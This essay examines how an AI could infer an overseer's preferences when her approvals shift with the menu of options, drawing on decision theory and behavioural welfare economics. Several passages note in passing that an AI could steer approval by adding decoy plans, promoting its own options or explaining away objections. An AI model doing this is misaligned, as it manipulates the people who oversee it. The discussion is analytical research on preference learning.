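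The rule is a problem for decision theorists who follow David Hume in holding that no single preference is irrational and that rationality excludes only certain combinations of preferences. To apply the rule, they must first judge whether a single preference, such as one between the two ways of staying at home, is rational. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs Broome's argument, which concludes that a Humean must either give up the view or accept that any pattern of choices is rational.

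An AI designer who adopted Broome's rule would also have to settle a question of value before he could say what the overseer was choosing between. Plan m moves the same records whether or not a is on the list. If a's presence doesn't affect how good it is to carry out m, then m is the same option in both cases, and the overseer's choices are inconsistent. But if striking a balance between the available extremes is worth something in itself, then m with a on the list is a different option from m without it, and her choices are consistent.

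Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" in the rule can mean two things. In a thin sense, the guest's choices only need to be consistent once we assume that she follows a norm of politeness. In a thick sense, we have to ask whether politeness was appropriate at that dinner, and perhaps what justifies politeness at all. The thick reading requires a moral theory and can be circular. Filipović adapts an example in which Maurice would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home after refusing to climb one. Whether this feeling makes staying at home a different outcome depends on whether it can justify a preference, which the rule was supposed to help decide.

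The philosopher James Dreier objects to the thin reading. A reason that would make sense of someone's choices may not be her reason, and if it isn't, she may simply have been inconsistent. The obvious repair is to include only features that the chooser herself cares about. Mamou argues that decision theory has always assumed that a description of the options includes everything relevant to the chooser, and has left the question of whether a description is adequate to a separate theory. Filipović replies that Herb's case then becomes a problem again. Herb does care whether Volkswagen is on offer, so on his own terms there are two ways of buying Fiat. The same interests would determine both what counts as an option and how the options rank, so it is hard to see how the two could ever conflict.

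Filipović's reply is convincing if we infer the features from the choices, because some feature will always fit. It is less convincing if the overseer gives her reason first, as a defender of Sen's view would also ask her to. If she says that the only thing about the list that matters to her is its bolder half, she commits to one of 10 patterns, and her next choice could prove her wrong. Herb could make such a commitment too, and his choices would fit it. He would still be a foolish investor, but an AI could predict his approval.

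Dreier suggests asking about choices that nobody can actually face, such as whether Maurice would prefer staying at home, as it is when the alternative is Rome, to going mountaineering. If he would, the relation between home and the mountains matters to him, and his preferences are transitive. Mamou objects that one has to know which relation to ask about. A second traveller, Mauricette, makes the same three choices as Maurice, but she is bothered by being in Italy when she could have stayed at home. She would probably rather ski than stay at home under any description, so she fails Maurice's test, though her choices seem just as reasonable as his.

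Neumann claims that an adequate description brings in no norms. Each feature in it can be a plain fact, but someone has to choose which facts to include. A plan's place on a list, the day the AI drew up the list and the font it used are all as factual as the number of records the plan moves. The only ground for including the plan's place and leaving out the day and the font is that the overseer cares about the place, or ought to. Part of her values therefore goes into the description before anyone consults her choices.

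Knowing that the overseer cares about the bolder half of the list is only part of knowing her preferences. The designer can still learn from her choices whether she avoids that half or seeks it out, and how much boldness she otherwise likes.

### What an AI would aim at

Write f(x, S) for the relevant feature that plan x has on menu S. On this view the AI has a fixed score V for pairs of a plan and a feature, and from each menu S it takes

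the plan x in S with the highest V(x, f(x, S)).

If f is the same for every plan on every menu, V is an ordinary score for actions, as Christiano's definition seemed to assume. If f(x, S) is the whole menu S, every pair of plan and menu is different, so V can reproduce any choices. The view is interesting between these extremes, where V is fixed and f picks out a few facts about the menu.

*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) presents a similar idea in choice theory. It models a person who attends to only some properties of the options and chooses the option whose properties she most prefers. These properties can include relations to the context, such as whether an option conforms to a social norm that applies there. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing this work, gives the example of people who care whether taking a biscuit would be polite. Politeness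 is not a property of the biscuit, so the model splits each alternative into an option and a context.

A short list of features also makes the target far easier to learn. Ten plans form 1,023 menus, and there are 5,120 ways to pair a plan with a menu that contains it. Using a single yes-or-no feature instead leaves at most 20 pairs to score.

But the AI has to find the right feature, and the overseer's choices may not identify it. Suppose the AI decides that she avoids the boldest plan on any list and takes the next boldest. This fits all four rows of the table, because on lists of two or three plans the bolder half contains only the boldest plan. If a reckless plan r is then added, an overseer who avoids the bolder half still picks m from the four, but one who avoids only the boldest plan picks a. After a perfect record on shorter lists, an AI with the wrong feature would therefore choose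 a and move every department at once.

Dietrich and List allow for a second kind of context-dependence, in which the features that matter change, and they use it to represent framing effects. If the overseer notices a plan's boldness when she sees a chart and its cost when she sees a spreadsheet, no single V describes her. The designers would have to add the format to the option's description, and they would need some reason to think she would want it there.

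Another drawback is that a plan has no approval value by itself, even when the AI knows f and V perfectly. Christiano's question about how good an action is has no answer until the list is complete. The AI cannot score plans one at a time as it thinks of them, because a later plan can change the features of an earlier one. It also cannot store the overseer's approval of m and use it next month. If plan a is withdrawn after she has approved m, the list contains m⁺ instead, which ranks below c. The AI would have to consult her again, or at least predict her answer again, even though m itself has not changed.

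For the same reason, whoever draws up the menu partly determines what the overseer approves, since adding a to a list of c and m turns m⁺ into m and lifts it above c. She might well object if the AI padded its list in this way. A fuller description could record who added each plan and why, so that m beside a serious proposal and m beside a decoy (an option that is rarely chosen but changes the choice between the others) would count as different options. The AI would then have to learn one more feature, which would be a fact about its own motives.

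## The view that menu effects are errors hiding a stable preference

Both Sen and the defenders of redescription assume that the overseer chose as she meant to. But people sometimes choose badly because they are tired or rushed, and someone who reviews dozens of an AI's plans a day will often be both. Many behavioural economists, who study how real choices depart from the standard theory, would say that she has a stable preference between c and m, and that one of her choices didn't reflect it.

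Suppose an overseer thinks m is the best plan and c the second best. When the AI proposes only these two, it sends a short message that describes c, the more cautious plan, first. She finds c acceptable and approves it without reading about m. When the AI also proposes a, it sends a table, and she reads every row and chooses m. Her choices are the same as those of an overseer who chooses the middle option, but plan a never affected what she thought of m. An AI that copied her choices would reproduce the effects of her skimming, whereas one that acted on her preference would favour m even when the only alternative was c.

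Some mistakes of this kind are beyond dispute. In certain energy markets, suppliers sell an identical product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue against the error view in general, but they accept that these customers would rather pay less. An AI that buys energy for them should not infer from their choices that they prefer higher bills.

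On this view, the overseer's choice from menu S is C(S) = p(R, S), where R is her stable ranking of the plans and p is the error-prone process that turns the ranking and the menu into a choice. The menu affects her choice through p and leaves R unchanged, so R would be the fixed target that Christiano's definition seemed to need. The AI's task is to infer R from C.

### Fitting the error and the preference together

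The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this task preference purification. One method is to specify how the error works, treat its size and the person's preferences as unknowns, and find the values that best fit her choices.

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer model menu effects this way. A consumer gives each attribute of a product, such as price or quality, a constant weight, but she focuses more on whichever attributes of a product differ most from the average on the menu. A new product changes the averages, so it can change her choice between two old ones even though the weights stay the same. An economist who observes enough of her choices can estimate those weights and treat them as her real preferences.

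Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker apply the same method to the case of a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient's earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments are inconsistent. The doctor fits a model in which the patient misweighs probabilities and gives losses extra weight, then sets both distortions to zero and chooses the treatment that ranks highest in the corrected model.

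AI researchers have tried this too. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes work by Owain Evans and colleagues on agents who walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. Some are easily tempted, so a nearby doughnut shop diverts them from a plan to eat elsewhere. From an agent's route, a program infers both which food it likes and how it makes decisions. The program does fairly well, but it considers only six kinds of decision-maker, none of them systematically perverse. Even then, some results take the form "either the agent's choices are very noisy or it is easily tempted".

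### When the AI is wrong about the menu

The skimming overseer shows that an AI can also go wrong by misjudging which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

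They study a robot that assumes a person picks x from menu S with probability

P(x | R, S) = exp(βR(x)) / Σ exp(βR(y)), with the sum over all y in S,

where R(x) is now the value she puts on x, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. This rule satisfies IIA, so the simulated people have no menu dependence at all, but the robot still needs the right S to learn R.

For example, suppose an AI starts out treating the overseer as equally likely to be bold, valuing c, m and a at 0, 1 and 2, or cautious, valuing them at 2, 1 and 0. She is in fact bold, but she notices only c and m, and she picks m. With β = 1, a bold overseer picks m from that pair with probability e/(e + 1), about 73 per cent, and a cautious one with probability 27 per cent. If the AI correctly assumes that she noticed only c and m, it should become 73 per cent sure that she is bold. If it assumes that she saw all three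 plans, its probabilities stay equal, because both kinds of overseer are equally likely to pick m. If it assumes that she was choosing between m and a, it becomes 73 per cent sure that she is cautious.

Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four simulated grids. A simulated person demonstrated the best route she could from a limited set, and a robot inferred how much she minded lava and delay. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set. Median regret was zero for every type of mistake, since the robot's beliefs often changed too little to alter its route. When the person's set and the robot's set both contained the best route, average regret was 0.04 if the robot's set was too small and -0.04 if it was too large.

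However, average regret rose to 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, when the person's set and the robot's set each contained routes that the other lacked and only the robot's contained the best one. The person's choice could then be the worst route in the robot's set, just as m is the worse plan in {m, a} for a bold overseer. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large set. That advice is riskier with an overseer who really does choose the middle option, because an AI that wrongly assumes she saw several bolder plans will read her choice of the middle plan as caution.

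### Why choices alone cannot reveal the error

Even if an AI knows every menu, the middle-choosing overseer's record fits at least three explanations. The numbers in the table are the values she puts on the plans, and she picks the plan with the highest total after any distortion.

| | Prefers c, drawn to compromises | Prefers m, timid when offered pairs | No error, reads the list as information |
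|---|---|---|---|
| Value of c | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Value of m | 4 | 5 | 5 if the list includes a bolder plan, otherwise 3 |
| Value of a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distortion | Adds 2 to a plan between two others | Takes 2 off the bolder plan in a pair | None |
| What the AI should do when c and m are available | c | m | m if it is safe, otherwise c |

The first overseer errs when shown three plans, and the second errs when shown two. The third takes a bolder plan on the list as a sign that m is feasible, so an AI that knows whether m is safe can rely on that knowledge instead of the list.

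In a later version of their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong proved how general the problem is. They call the process p a planner. It takes a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and produces a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. A planner p and a reward function R explain a policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can explain any policy when paired with a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward function is. More observation does not help, since the theorem holds even if the AI knows what the person would do in every situation.

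An AI cannot protect itself by choosing a compromise policy. For any reward function R, a policy's return on −R is exactly the negative of its return on R. Its shortfalls from the best possible returns on R and on −R therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst possible returns on R, so at least one shortfall is half that gap or more. Since R and −R both fit the overseer's behaviour when each is paired with a suitable planner, the AI always risks a shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

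Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that the simplest explanations are useless. For the middle-choosing overseer, they include:

- She wants nothing, and picks the middle plan by rote.
- She wants to make exactly the choices she makes, and always succeeds.
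- She wants to avoid exactly those choices, and always fails.

Each explanation can be written as her choice rule plus a few more instructions. No explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function has to produce that rule. The second explanation is the same two-tier ranking that made redescription trivial when each option's description included its whole menu.

A believable explanation must also specify which choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. Mindermann and Armstrong argue, but do not prove, that this takes a lot of extra information. With anchoring bias, for example, an irrelevant number influences what people will pay, and a full explanation would have to cover why the effect appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

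Favoring the simplest explanation does not even distinguish a sensible preference from its opposite. We can take the overseer who prefers c and is drawn to compromises, and reverse her values so that she likes a best and c least. If we also give her a planner that reverses the values again before adding the bonus for compromises, her choices stay the same, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. An AI that served these reversed values would move every department at once.

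The measure of complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character, but they would have to know that explanation already. The result assumes a language that needs only a few instructions for operations such as changing a sign or finding a maximum, which is a mild assumption.

### What would separate the explanations

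People judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI would need some of these assumptions too, and a few modest ones would help a lot with the middle-choosing overseer.

The AI's designers could tell her that plan a is on the list only because of a clerical error. If she reads the list as information, she should go back to c. If she is drawn to compromises, she should still pick m, as long as m's position attracts her and not her belief that somebody proposed a seriously. To find out whether she is timid with pairs, they could show her c and m when she is rested and has an hour to spare. If she now picks m, that supports the second explanation, but only if her unhurried choices express her preference better than her quick ones.

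Records of how she decided would also help. If a log records that she never opened the description of m, few people would claim she weighed it against c. The log is evidence about the planner as well as its output, but using it still requires assuming that a choice made without reading an option is weak evidence of that option's value.

The designers could ask her which choice she would take back, but her answer might be unreliable. Mindermann and Armstrong cite studies in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and others in which people were partly blind to their own biases. Experiments are needed to find out whether people disown their inconsistent choices.

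### Whether there is a preference to recover

All of this assumes that the overseer has a settled preference that is hard to find. Infante and colleagues doubt this assumption. In an experiment they describe, students valued a coffee mug at a median of $3.12 when they could choose between the mug and money, but at $7.12 when they already had the mug and could sell it. The difference looks irrational, since both groups could leave with the same things. But it doesn't follow that $3.12 is too low, that $7.12 is too high, or that any figure is right, because there is no independent standard here like the energy customers' lower bill.

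They argue that the error view models a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has complete and consistent preferences, but the shell gives it faulty information and carries out its decisions badly. Psychologists have a good deal to say about the shell, but nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent. The popular division of the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one doesn't explain this. The slow system evolved later and seems mainly to support the fast one, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a full set of preferences by itself.

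They test the idea on an imaginary man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is more prominent on the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with unlimited intelligence, information, memory and self-control. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if these considerations do not settle which is better, he can choose the more prominent one, as Joe does, without making a mistake in reasoning, so removing Joe's limitations need not remove the effect of prominence.

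The overseer may be in the same position. Plan c is safer and plan m finishes sooner, and she could know every relevant fact about both without finding either better overall. She might then choose m because it is the compromise, without any distortion in her judgment. Defenders of the error view can still answer this objection well when they can identify a specific fault, such as the overseer having stopped reading after the first plan. Infante and colleagues' objection is strongest when the only evidence of a fault is the inconsistency itself.

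Lukas Beck, in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purified preferences are those that would make her attitudes fit together, purification does not require the doubtful psychological assumption that an inner agent already holds them. But this does not determine which preference an AI should serve, because the overseer's choices would be consistent whether she always favoured c over m or always favoured m over c.

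Hausman has also defended his position, and Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their 2016 reply, *'On the Econ within'*, that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. They allow for a more modest version, which they call regularisation. A doctor may need a consistent model of a patient's preferences to choose a treatment, and can build one from inconsistent answers without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted. An AI's designers could do the same for an overseer, but they would then be responsible for putting c above m and could not claim that the overseer already held that ranking.

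### Asking what she would say on reflection

Christiano's idealised Hugh offers another way to recover a settled preference. The AI predicts what the overseer would say with enough time and information to avoid errors, instead of modelling the errors themselves. In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the appeal of this approach with a man about to drink bleach that he thinks is water. An accurate model of the man predicts that he will drink it. If the AI replaces the man's beliefs in the model with its own and runs it again, the model predicts that he will ask for water.

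This works well for the overseer who reads the list as information, because the AI can replace her guess about what is feasible with the facts. If she already knows the facts, more information may not settle her choice between c and m. Infante and colleagues discuss an example of reflection from the statistician Leonard Savage. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, and his own theory of rational choice ruled out this combination.

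Savage redescribed all four gambles as draws from the same hundred lottery tickets. He saw that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either choice, asked himself what he preferred for the remaining 11, and reversed his second preference. He felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had found a third way of looking at the problem and decided to trust it. Another line of reflection might have led him to reverse his first preference instead.

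Philosophers have made a similar objection to theories that define a person's good as what she would want if fully informed. Richard Brandt held that the facts should be as vivid to her as possible. In 1988 David Velleman objected that the same facts can be vivid in several ways, and each may move her differently. An overseer might read in a table that a migration has a 1 per cent chance of failing, or watch an interview with an employee who went unpaid after a migration failed. Both can convey the risk accurately, but she may be more inclined to choose c after the interview.

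Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that becoming fully informed may also change the person who is judging. Norlin (1995), reviewing her argument, explains that understanding some facts requires emotional capacities the person lacks. Someone without empathy cannot fully grasp how her bluntness hurts her friends, but if she acquired empathy, she might no longer care about the same things. Her informed self's advice could then move her no more than a chocolate-lover's advice would move someone who hates chocolate. David Sobel, another critic, argues that the order of learning matters too, because an adviser who has to experience two lives to compare them will see the second in light of the first.

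Norlin replies that these arguments work only against theories that require full information, meaning everything there is to know about the options. A theory could instead be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a University of Manitoba thesis, answers Rosati differently, by including a person's ideals of who she wants to be among the motives with which she considers the facts. Both replies seem sufficient for a database migration, because the overseer does not need a new personality to understand downtime and risk. But she can still learn the facts about them in different orders and formats.

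Yudkowsky accepts that reflection may not give a single answer. He proposes evaluating a spread of possible reflections and combining their results through something like a parliamentary vote. He also denies that an adviser must experience everything firsthand. A person addicted to heroin thinks taking it is an excellent idea, but that is no reason to give it to him before he is addicted, so the adviser should judge possible experiences by the person's present values. He concedes that Sobel's problem about order then arises in working out what those values are.

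An AI could apply the first of these proposals by predicting the overseer's verdict after many courses of reflection. If she favoured m over c after nearly all of them, whatever the menu, then her choice of c from the pair would look like a mistake. If half of them ended with c, a vote could still produce a winner, but the result would depend on which courses of reflection the designers had included. For such reasons, Joe Carlsmith doubts in *On the limits of idealized values* that an idealised self can provide a privileged standard of value unless strong empirical assumptions hold. Reflection might also confirm the menu dependence it was supposed to remove, since the overseer might reflect for a week and still want the middle plan from every list because she believes in striking a balance.

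## The view that only approval which survives changes of menu counts

Even if reflection never settles whether the overseer prefers c or m, she passes over plan a whenever either is available. An AI could act on that pattern and treat her preference between c and m as unsettled, without first deciding which of her choices were mistakes.

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, turned this idea into a general method for judging what is good for people whose choices conflict. A person unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, if

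y ∉ C(S) for every menu S that contains both x and y.

She doesn't have to choose x from all of these menus, as long as she never chooses y. The middle-choosing overseer has three plans, so there are three pairs to compare.

| Pair | Menus that contain both | Her choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and a | {c, a}, {c, m, a} | c, m | c above a |
| m and a | {m, a}, {c, m, a} | m, m | m above a |
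| c and m | {c, m}, {c, m, a} | c, m | unranked |

P* therefore gives the AI an incomplete target, a ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared.

### What the relation guarantees

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles. Suppose that x P* y, y P* z and z P* x. The overseer has to choose something from {x, y, z}, but x rules out y, y rules out z, and z rules out x, so she could choose nothing. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

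The proof requires her choice from every finite menu, including menus that nobody has shown her. Suppose she picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. If we know only these choices, P* is circular. If we then learn that she would pick x from all three, P* no longer ranks z above x, because she would pick x even when z is available. P* still ranks x above y and y above z, but it doesn't rank x against z, so it is no longer circular but is not always transitive.

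By a second theorem, P* is the most informative relation that never overrules a choice. A relation overrules a choice if it ranks something on the menu above the option she picked. Suppose some other relation puts x above y and never overrules her. Then she can't have picked y from any menu containing x, so x P* y already holds. Any relation that adds comparisons to P* therefore overrules at least one of her choices.

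Neither proof uses her reasons for choosing as she did. P* is the same whether she is drawn to compromises, is timid when choosing between two options, or treats the list as information, so designers can use P* without knowing which explanation is correct.

If an overseer passes over option a only because of a norm, this view would still be misleading about what the overseer would approve if the norm were lifted. Bernheim and Rangel would not call this a failure, since they base welfare on the choices themselves rather than on an underlying ranking.

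The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of preference purification, also objects to P*. He asks why a measure of people's welfare should consist only of the comparisons that don't depend on context when their choices do. Thoma (2021) defends Bernheim and Rangel against this objection in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. She argues that people care about several features of their options, and that these concerns are often too vague to fix one correct trade-off. Each of a person's conflicting choices is then a permissible way of balancing them, and an option she never chooses does badly however she balances them. On this reading, P* leaves c and m unranked because she has no settled preference between them.

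### Adding a bolder plan

We now add plan e, which moves everything at once and switches off the old database the same night. The overseer still takes the middle plan, so she picks a from {c, a, e} and from {m, a, e}. This means c and m no longer rule out a. She never picks e when anything else is available, so P* now ranks c, m and a above e but does not rank those three against each other.

As the number of plans grows, P* ranks a smaller share of the pairs. Given any two plans other than the boldest on offer, she picks the more cautious one, but she picks the bolder one once the boldest plan is added, so P* cannot rank the two. With ten plans, P* ranks only 9 of the 45 pairs, placing the boldest plan below each of the others. If the engineers can always think of a bolder plan, P* ends up ruling out nothing. In general, admitting more menus can remove comparisons from P* but can never add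 any between existing options.

Bernheim and Rangel accept that P* ranks few options when choices conflict severely. They also prove that P* approaches an ordinary ranking as a person's choices get closer to the ones that ranking would produce. How much an AI could learn from P* therefore depends on how much real overseers' choices shift with the menu. The overseer who chooses the middle option is an extreme case.

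She is also unusually rigid, and would approve a plan that destroys the records if it fell in the middle of the list. A more realistic overseer would first strike out every plan that loses records and then take the middle of the rest. For that overseer, P* would rank every sound plan above every destructive one, and adding plans to the list would not change that. P* is more useful for this kind of prohibition than for choosing among sound plans.

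### Choices made under different frames

The overseer may also answer differently on her phone than at her desk, even when the menu is the same. Bernheim and Rangel's full definition covers this case by requiring that she never choose y when x is available, whatever the menu or the circumstances of the choice, such as the order of the options or which one is the default.

*(A, f)* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) independently developed a similar framework. It describes a choice situation by a menu A and a frame f. A frame is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. In this framework, x ranks above y if the chooser picks x from the pair {x, y} in every frame. An overseer who picks c from {c, m} on her phone and m at her desk has no ranking of the two under either definition.

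The definitions give different results over larger menus. Salant and Rubinstein's relation is based only on choices between pairs, so it ranks the middle-choosing overseer's plans in the order c, m, a and does not account for her choice of m from all three. They show that it does account for a person's choices if she follows some ordering within each frame and her choices also satisfy a version of expansion consistency across frames. The middle-choosing overseer follows no ordering in any frame, so their relation is better suited to framing than to menu dependence.

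They also show that a ranking can reveal little when it ignores how frames work. For example, a consumer might multiply each product's value by the number of advertisements for it and buy the product with the highest result. Enough advertising can get her to buy any product, so the ranking places no product unambiguously above another, even though she values them differently. Likewise, an AI that could promote its plans without limit would leave its overseer with no unambiguous choices.

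In another of their models, a person considers only the first few options in a fixed order, and the number varies with how much attention she pays. Their relation ranks x above y exactly when she prefers x and comes to it first. Suppose one overseer likes m best, then c, then a, and reads plans in the order c, m, a. Another likes c best, then m, then a, and reads them in the order m, c, a. For both overseers, the relation ranks c and m above a but does not rank c and m against each other. It treats reading order and preference alike, even though an AI that writes the list controls only the reading order.

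This view depends on what counts as a frame. Salant and Rubinstein exclude anything that changes the outcome itself. If a matchmaker picks different husbands for two women, the woman is not a frame, because changing her changes the marriage. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what happens when someone else makes the decision. A car's colour means the same whoever picks the car, so it belongs to the option. "Chosen by her on Monday" stops being true when another person chooses, so it belongs to the circumstances of the choice.

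This test suits an AI that acts on an overseer's behalf, and it helps somewhat in deciding which features belong in an option's description. The number of records m moves is part of the plan, but the fact that the overseer picked m herself as a compromise is not, because that stops being true when the AI picks it. An overseer who thinks a balanced plan is better whoever chooses it could reject that division. In *The view from Manywhere*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) object that what economists call mere context reflects the economists' own value judgements. A diner may care where on the counter a dessert stands, and Lecouteux and Mitrouchev see no reason why a theorist should be entitled to tell him that it doesn't matter.

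### Best options and unbeaten options

An AI with an incomplete ranking can't always look for the best option. In his 1997 paper, Sen called an option optimal if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and maximal if nothing else on the menu beats it. On {c, m, a}, c and m are both maximal under P*, but P* gives no ground for calling either optimal. Because P* has no circles, every finite menu has at least one maximal option. Sen's illustration was Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Both haystacks are maximal, and starving is worse than either.

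So the AI should first discard a. It could then ask the overseer about c and m, though her answer would depend on whether a was still on the list. It could also leave the records where they are until somebody decides, but waiting is another option, so the designers need to know whether she ever accepts it. Or it could pick either c or m, perhaps c because the company can extend a small migration later.

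Whatever the overseer would pick from the AI's menu is unbeaten on that menu, so an AI that follows her menu-specific choice, as Sen's view recommends, never violates P*. But an AI can comply with P* without following her choice. When all three plans are available, P* permits c, although she would pick m.

Bernheim and Rangel defend this permissiveness with an example based loosely on an experiment with jam. A shopper takes strawberry whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Taking nothing may be best for her when there are thirty, because she chose it. But strawberry may be better for her, because she chose it over each of the others when the decision was less overwhelming. This is a good reason to keep c open if the longer list confused the overseer. But if she understood all three plans and wanted the middle one, an AI that carried out c would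 be ignoring a clear answer.

Two options can be unranked without being equally good. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, imagines someone who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put. The object is unranked against both $4 and $4.10. If it were exactly as good as $4, it would have to rank below $4.10.

This matters when an AI makes a series of free choices. It could trade $4.90 of this person's money for the object, and then the object for $3.10. Neither trade replaces an option with one that P* ranks lower, but together they cost her $1.80. Bernheim and Rangel show that a stricter rule avoids such losses. Under this rule, the AI swaps y for x only if she is willing to choose x whenever both are available and she is willing to choose y. It would then keep the $4.90, and it would not switch from c to m halfway through a migration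 without new instructions.

### Counting how often each option wins

One way to learn more from an inconsistent record is to count how often the overseer makes each choice. P* gives a single choice as much weight as a thousand, so if she once approves a by clicking the wrong button, c no longer rules out a. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, instead look for the complete ranking closest to all her choices. For each choice, they count the options on the menu that a candidate ranking places above the one she picked. They then take the ranking with the lowest average count, which they call the swaps preference.

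If the middle-choosing overseer sees each of the four menus of c, m and a equally often, two rankings tie for best. The ranking c, m, a has one option out of place because she picks m over c from the full menu, and the ranking m, c, a has one out of place because she picks c over m from the pair. If she sees the pair {c, m} more often than the full menu, c ranks first, and if she sees the full menu more often, m does. If e is added and she sees all eleven menus of two or more plans equally often, m ranks first and e last, with c and a tied. The method always produces an answer, but whoever decides how often to show each menu influences that answer.

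Counting can reverse a ranking given by P*. In an example from Apesteguia and Ballester, a person nearly always faces {x, y}, where she picks x, or {y, z}, where she picks y. On rare occasions she picks z from {x, z} and y from {x, y, z}. The swaps preference ranks x first, then y, then z. But she never picks x when z is available, so P* puts z above x. The count is right if the rare choices were slips, but P* is better supported if she chose carefully from menus she rarely faced.

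Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method finds a person's true ranking if, for any two options, she picks the better one more often than the worse one from menus that contain both. This condition holds for several common models of random error. It can fail when people overlook good options, as the overseer did when she approved c without reading about m. So the method needs no detailed theory of error, but it assumes that errors don't systematically favour worse options.

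### Discarding suspect menus

Bernheim and Rangel prefer to leave out choices that the person made under a misunderstanding. Fewer menus mean fewer conflicts, so P* can rank more pairs. In the overseer's case, discarding one menu is enough to rank all three plans. If the designers discard her choice from {c, m}, P* ranks the plans m, c, a. If they discard her choice from {c, m, a} instead, it ranks them c, m, a. These rankings match those from the two error theories, so a designer who chooses which menu to discard is in effect choosing a theory of her mistakes.

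Bernheim tries to limit this power by requiring more than a conflict between two choices. There must be evidence that the chooser misunderstood her options and would have chosen differently had she understood them. He imagines Norma, who chooses a yellow box and finds pears in it. She may say she wishes she had taken the red box only because she has changed her mind. But if she says she had forgotten the yellow box held pears and would otherwise have taken the red one, she has identified a mistake. The analyst can then discard her choice without knowing what she thought was in the box. A log showing that the overseer never opened the description of m would be similar evidence against her choice from {c, m}, provided she would have picked m after reading it.

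Bernheim applies the same standard to a study of sales tax by Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft. Shoppers bought less when price tags included the tax than when the shop added it at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft treated purchases made without the tax on the tag as mistakes, even though their own survey found that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim suggests that the new tags may have made people think about handing money to the government, which would change their judgement without correcting an error. By his standard, both sets of choices should count until somebody shows otherwise.

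If the designers ask the overseer which of her conflicting choices to follow, her answer is another choice made in its own circumstances, as Bernheim and Rangel point out. It can settle the conflict only if the designers have already decided to give more weight to choices about choices. Her answer may still be useful if it shows that she misread something.

These rules make it hard to discard a choice merely because it is inconvenient, which seems the right default for an AI that might otherwise explain away its overseer's objections. However, they will often leave c and m unranked. Thoma accepts this because she thinks it is better to leave a comparison open than to override someone's choice on thin evidence.

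But Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, show that errors can mislead even about two options that a person always ranks the same way. Suppose she ranks four options v, x, y, w on one occasion and w, x, y, v on another, putting x above y both times. Suppose also that whenever she reverses two options, she reverses everything that lies between them in her true ranking. Then only two true rankings fit both reports, v, y, x, w and w, y, x, v, and both put y above x. In either case, one report reverses her whole true ranking and the other swaps only the middle two.

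Bernheim replies to a similar criticism that an analyst with evidence for such a model should use it at the start, when deciding which choices to trust. That answers the objection, but it means P* can do without a theory of error only until somebody finds good evidence for one. If the designers learned that the overseer never reads the last row of a table, where the AI had always listed the boldest plan, they would have to discard every choice in which she passed over a in favour of c or m. Her record would then contain no evidence against moving the whole company at once.

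## The view that approval is constructed when the overseer is asked

Bernheim and Rangel's relation assumes that the overseer has a choice for every menu, even menus she has never seen. The psychologist Paul Slovic gives reasons to doubt this in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). He argues that people facing an important, complex or unfamiliar decision construct their preference as they answer, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind, rather than looking it up on a "master list".

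Slovic opens with a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing" until he calls them. Economists who treat menu effects as errors see the overseer as the first umpire. There is a fact about whether she prefers c or m, but she may misreport it. Slovic thinks preferences are often more like the calls of the third umpire, who creates the fact by announcing it.

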